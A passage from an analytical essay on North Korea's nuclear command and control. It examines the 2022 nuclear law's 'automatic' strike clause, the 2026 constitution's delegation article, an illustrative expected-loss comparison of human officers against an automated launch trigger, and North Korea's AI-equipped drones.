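Delegation and pre-delegation both depend on trusting officers, and Kim's record suggests that he doesn't. He has replaced senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did. Devolution has a different problem, which is that naming an heir in a system built around one leader gives ambitious people someone to gather around.

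The automatic model avoids both problems because only Kim ever decides. He could keep warheads and missiles in separate places, under separate chains of command, until a crisis. But any launch would then depend on his order reaching the crews.

### The law of September 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, replaced the country's 2013 nuclear law with a new one of 11 sections. NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* calls the new law's passages on command and control the most detailed official statements on the subject.

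Under the law, the nuclear forces obey the "monolithic command" of the president of state affairs, who has "all decisive powers" over the weapons. This is Kim's title (also translated as "chairman") as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body. In 2013, final authority belonged to the supreme commander of the army. Kim holds both posts, so he kept the authority, but 38 North's analysis suggests the change may reflect problems between him and the army.

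A "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints, is to assist him throughout the process from decision to launch. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor, predicts in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that its role will remain nominal. The organization is relevant to AI delegation because a machine that launched by itself would remove its members' role in the launch.

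The clause that drew the most attention covers an enemy attack that puts the command and control system "in danger". In that case "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The condition is loose, since it doesn't require Kim to be dead or the attack to be nuclear. In any large war the United States and South Korea would probably bomb communication centres on the first day, and an officer who read the clause literally could then conclude that the condition had been met. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether the system is in danger.

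The law also lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. Jun finds that they cover almost any conceivable crisis. They include an attack on the leadership that seems imminent, a conventional war that drags on, and a catastrophe that threatens the state's existence, which in Jun's view could have domestic causes. South Korea plans to strike first if a North Korean nuclear attack looks imminent, so either side's precautions could lead the other to fire.

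The law also requires the forces to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances". Jun thinks this would put them on higher alert than those of most small and medium-sized nuclear powers, with safeguards that are probably worse.

### The constitution of March 2026

North Korea's assembly amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. South Korea's government released a text in May, and North Korea published its own on the state web portal Naenara in November (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). A South Korean newspaper found that the two versions agree, according to Cole (2026), *North Korea drops new constitution*.

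The new Article 89 makes Kim's command of the nuclear forces explicit, whereas the 2023 constitution mentioned only "all armed forces". In the Institute for the Study of War's translation, Kim "may also delegate" the right to use nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation.

Much of the press reported something stronger. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026), for example, says the military now has to retaliate if a foreign enemy assassinates Kim. That confuses Article 89 with the "automatic" clause in the 2022 law. Article 89 allows Kim to delegate but does not require him to. It sets no conditions or trigger, and it does not specify whether he would delegate in peacetime, in a crisis, or in a sealed order that takes effect on his death.

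Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War writes that North Korea had never mentioned delegation in its nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article publicises plans that have probably existed for years, and traces them to the 2022 law. But the same website's analysis of that law found no sign in it that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The institute is right about the wording, since a body that could only "assist" in 2022 can now receive the authority itself. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether the secret plans also changed.

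Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* cites a South Korean report that links the amendment to the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and the killing of Ayatollah Khamenei. The timing fits, since the assembly met 23 days after Khamenei's death. But North Korea had feared an attack on its leadership long before then, as the 2022 law shows, and the assembly also settled other matters in the session, such as abandoning reunification with the South.

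Several of the other amendments strengthen Kim. *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026) notes that the assembly has lost its power to remove him, while he can veto its laws and force its deputies to resign. The new preamble says the state conducts all its affairs according to "the leader's ideas and intentions" (*Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, translated by the Pyongyang Examiner, 2026). The amended constitution therefore allows Kim to share his authority over nuclear weapons while giving him more control over anyone who might share it. The nuclear command organisation also appears to answer to the State Affairs Commission rather than the army.

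### What "automatic" could mean

In ordinary legal language, something happens automatically if nobody has to decide on it again, as when a lease renews automatically though a clerk does the paperwork. On this reading, Kim has left standing orders that officers would carry out if an attack cut him off. 38 North's 2022 analysis favours this reading and predicts that the orders would be to launch whatever weapons are available, from sites and at targets chosen beforehand, without review by surviving leaders.

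The evidence for standing orders is fairly good. The law refers to an advance plan and gives people a role throughout the process. Ankit Panda, an American specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, suggested a variant to Reuters in 2022, in which a senior official might have instructions to authorise the strikes if Kim is killed (published in The Business Standard as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*). Article 89 is consistent with both standing orders and Panda's variant.

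North Korea's announced drills fit them too. In March 2023 state media described a two-day exercise in which units practised switching to a nuclear counter-attack and then fired a missile whose mock warhead exploded 800 metres above the sea. Days later Kim inspected a system called the "nuclear trigger", which state media said was for managing all the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 rocket units trained under it for the first time, after receiving a nuclear alert named "Volcano". Han sees growing skill in these exercises, including in checking that an order is genuine, which crews need to do only if a person or an office sends them orders.

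None of the announced drills seems to have rehearsed the situation the "automatic" clause covers, in which Kim is dead or out of contact. A ruler has reason not to let officers practise acting without him.

A second possibility is a technical trigger, a system that would detect an attack on the command network and send the launch order itself. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* takes the clause to describe "an automated nuclear retaliation system". When North Korea reorganised its missile forces in 2014, it said that it had automated their launch systems, according to a paper by Cheon for the Nautilus Institute, a research group. The name "nuclear trigger" also sounds like evidence for such a system.

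All of this evidence is weak. The automated launch systems may only be computers on the vehicles that aim and prepare the missiles, as in many armies. The name appears to belong to a network for passing on alerts and orders. North Korea has never described sensors or a device that would replace the person giving the order, although describing one would help a government deter an attack on its leader.

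The clause could also be a bluff. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* regards it as a signal that killing the leaders would not prevent a nuclear strike, and 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* also treats it as a deterrent. Such a message can work even without a real system for automatic retaliation, as long as the enemy believes it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes sense only for a system meant to be used. North Korea has instead publicized the threat of automatic retaliation while keeping secret how it would carry it out. IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022) says that the law contained little that the regime had not already said or done that year, and that its purpose was partly to make the threat more credible.

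But the standing orders probably exist, because they are so easy to issue. Kim needs only to write an order and give it to people who can authenticate it, much as British prime ministers do with their letters of last resort. If North Korea is bluffing, it is about how certain the orders are to be carried out, and the word "automatically" hides that uncertainty.

### Why Arceneaux is unsure

Arceneaux's decision tree predicts conditional control, because North Korea has a stronger enemy across a land border and its ruler has reason to fear rivals. Arceneaux reports the tree's score both with and without this case, however, because there are no insiders to interview and almost nothing is known about custody of the weapons or locks on them. The remaining evidence is official doctrine, which may overstate the government's readiness to fire because it wants its enemies to believe it would.

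The newer documents have the same weakness, but they make assertive control hard to maintain, because no weapons would be ready to launch under the "automatic" clause. Suppose Kim has signed an order to retaliate if he is killed. The missile crews can't obey it if the warheads are still in storage under another chain of command when he dies. Kim must therefore let the crews join the warheads to the missiles before the attack. He could do this at the start of a crisis, which is conditional control, or keep some missiles armed in peacetime, as the requirement for constant readiness might imply.

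Narang reaches a similar conclusion from the state of the country's communications. North Korea was rumoured to have relied at one point on its mobile phone network to command its nuclear forces, and an enemy would probably jam that network as soon as a crisis began. Narang writes that Kim "would not be irrational" to let crews have usable weapons once he orders them assembled.

Arceneaux's prediction looks more plausible after 2026 than before, but it is still unconfirmed because Article 89 concerns the authority to use nuclear weapons, while the prediction concerns the ability to use them. Kim might delegate authority but withhold the code needed to use the weapons, if they have coded locks. Outsiders don't know whether they do.

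### The case for a machine

North Korea has the strongest motives for automation of any nuclear-armed state. The vulnerability and substitution hypotheses both apply, because its forces might not survive an attack and Kim distrusts his commanders.

Officers might also disobey standing orders, a flaw that a machine would not share. The orders tell them to start a nuclear exchange after the man who could punish them for disobeying has died. Retaliating would almost certainly get them killed, and an enemy could offer to spare those who refused. 38 North's 2022 analysis raises this doubt about whether a successor would retaliate, and it applies equally to a colonel.

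The worked example assigned invented losses of 100 to a failure to retaliate and 2,000 to an unwanted launch. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance in a crisis that an attack cuts Kim off. Central control then has an expected loss of 40. Giving officers standing orders lowers it to 30 if they would refuse to launch half the time (a loss of 20) and would launch without cause in 0.5 per cent of crises (a loss of 10). A machine that fails to fire in 30 per cent of the cases where it should has an expected loss of 12 before counting false launches, so it beats the officers only if it launches falsely in fewer than 0.9 per cent of crises.

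North Korea would find it harder than the Soviet engineers did to build a trigger that good. Perimeter's sensors were meant to detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The attack Kim fears would probably come from conventional missiles aimed at a bunker, and their seismic signals would be much like those from the rest of a bombing campaign. The machine would therefore have to rely more on silence from headquarters. Silence is a poor signal because North Korea's enemies would try to jam its communications, and its equipment may fail anyway. If even one crisis in twenty brought such a blackout while Kim was alive, a trigger that relied on silence would have a false launch rate of 5 per cent, more than five times the limit.

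Better sensors would help, but North Korea has few. It has no known early-warning satellites. It put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023, and a launch the following May failed. Missiles and aircraft based in South Korea could arrive within minutes, so warning software would have little time even with good data.

Kim's own interests also weigh against an automatic trigger. It could fire while he was alive in a tunnel with a broken telephone line, and the American response would then kill him. He would also lose the ability to stop a war, which is worth more to him than revenge. The threat of retaliation protects him only while he is alive, so he most needs his enemies to believe it. A machine would strengthen that belief only if they could see it, and Kim is unlikely to let them.

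He could reduce the danger by switching the trigger on only in a crisis, as the Soviet leaders planned to do. But he would then be relying on it when blackouts and false reports are most common. A small, hand-picked command organisation looks like the better choice for him. Its members can wait, ask questions and check whether he is dead, and he can dismiss them at any time. Oh reports that in June 2026 the party replaced the head of its Organization and Guidance Department, which oversees its officials, after only four months.

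This is some evidence against the substitution hypothesis in the state where it should be most likely to hold. Kim seems to have responded to distrust by choosing his people more carefully, and the 2026 revision names an organisation to receive his authority. But the evidence covers only what he has published, and if he had built a trigger, he might keep its details secret.

### Drones and artificial intelligence

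North Korea is much more open about using machines in conventional war. In August 2024 Kim watched tests of attack drones, some of which resembled the Israeli Harop and the Russian Lancet, and that November he ordered mass production. In March 2025 state media said he had inspected new AI-equipped attack drones and wanted uncrewed weapons and AI to have top priority. He told the party congress in early 2026 to develop AI for defence. According to a Council on Foreign Relations news summary, North Korea also tested what state media called AI-guided cruise missiles that year, and Kim planned to give them to front-line units facing South Korea.

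State media use the term "AI" freely, and photographs can't show whether a drone finds its own target or an operator picks it through a camera. A cruise missile's guidance software may only help it recognise the terrain on the way to a target that an officer selected, which would not be delegation to a machine.

Pyongyang has military reasons to want more than that. South Korea and the United States are good at jamming, so a drone that needs no radio link is valuable, as Russia has found. North Korean soldiers saw this when they fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region from late 2024. Drones are also cheap compared with the modern fighters that North Korea lacks.

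One North Korean project combines an uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear weapon, a pairing on the list of dangerous automation drawn from Horowitz's examples. In March 2023 North Korea announced that it had tested Haeil, an underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead into enemy ports, and that the drone had cruised for more than 59 hours before exploding a test charge. South Korea's military thought the claims were exaggerated. If the drone works as described, a person would still decide to send it, but communicating with a small underwater vessel is so difficult that Kim might be unable to call it back. A ruler determined never to lose control would presumably keep it in harbour until he had decided to use it.

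Armed drones also weaken the case that machines make a nervous ruler safer, because a few disloyal operators could use them as easily as loyal ones could. A plotter who once needed a tank regiment to reach Kim might need only a van and a handful of drones. If Kim thinks about this, he will care more about who controls access to the drones than about how well they choose their targets.
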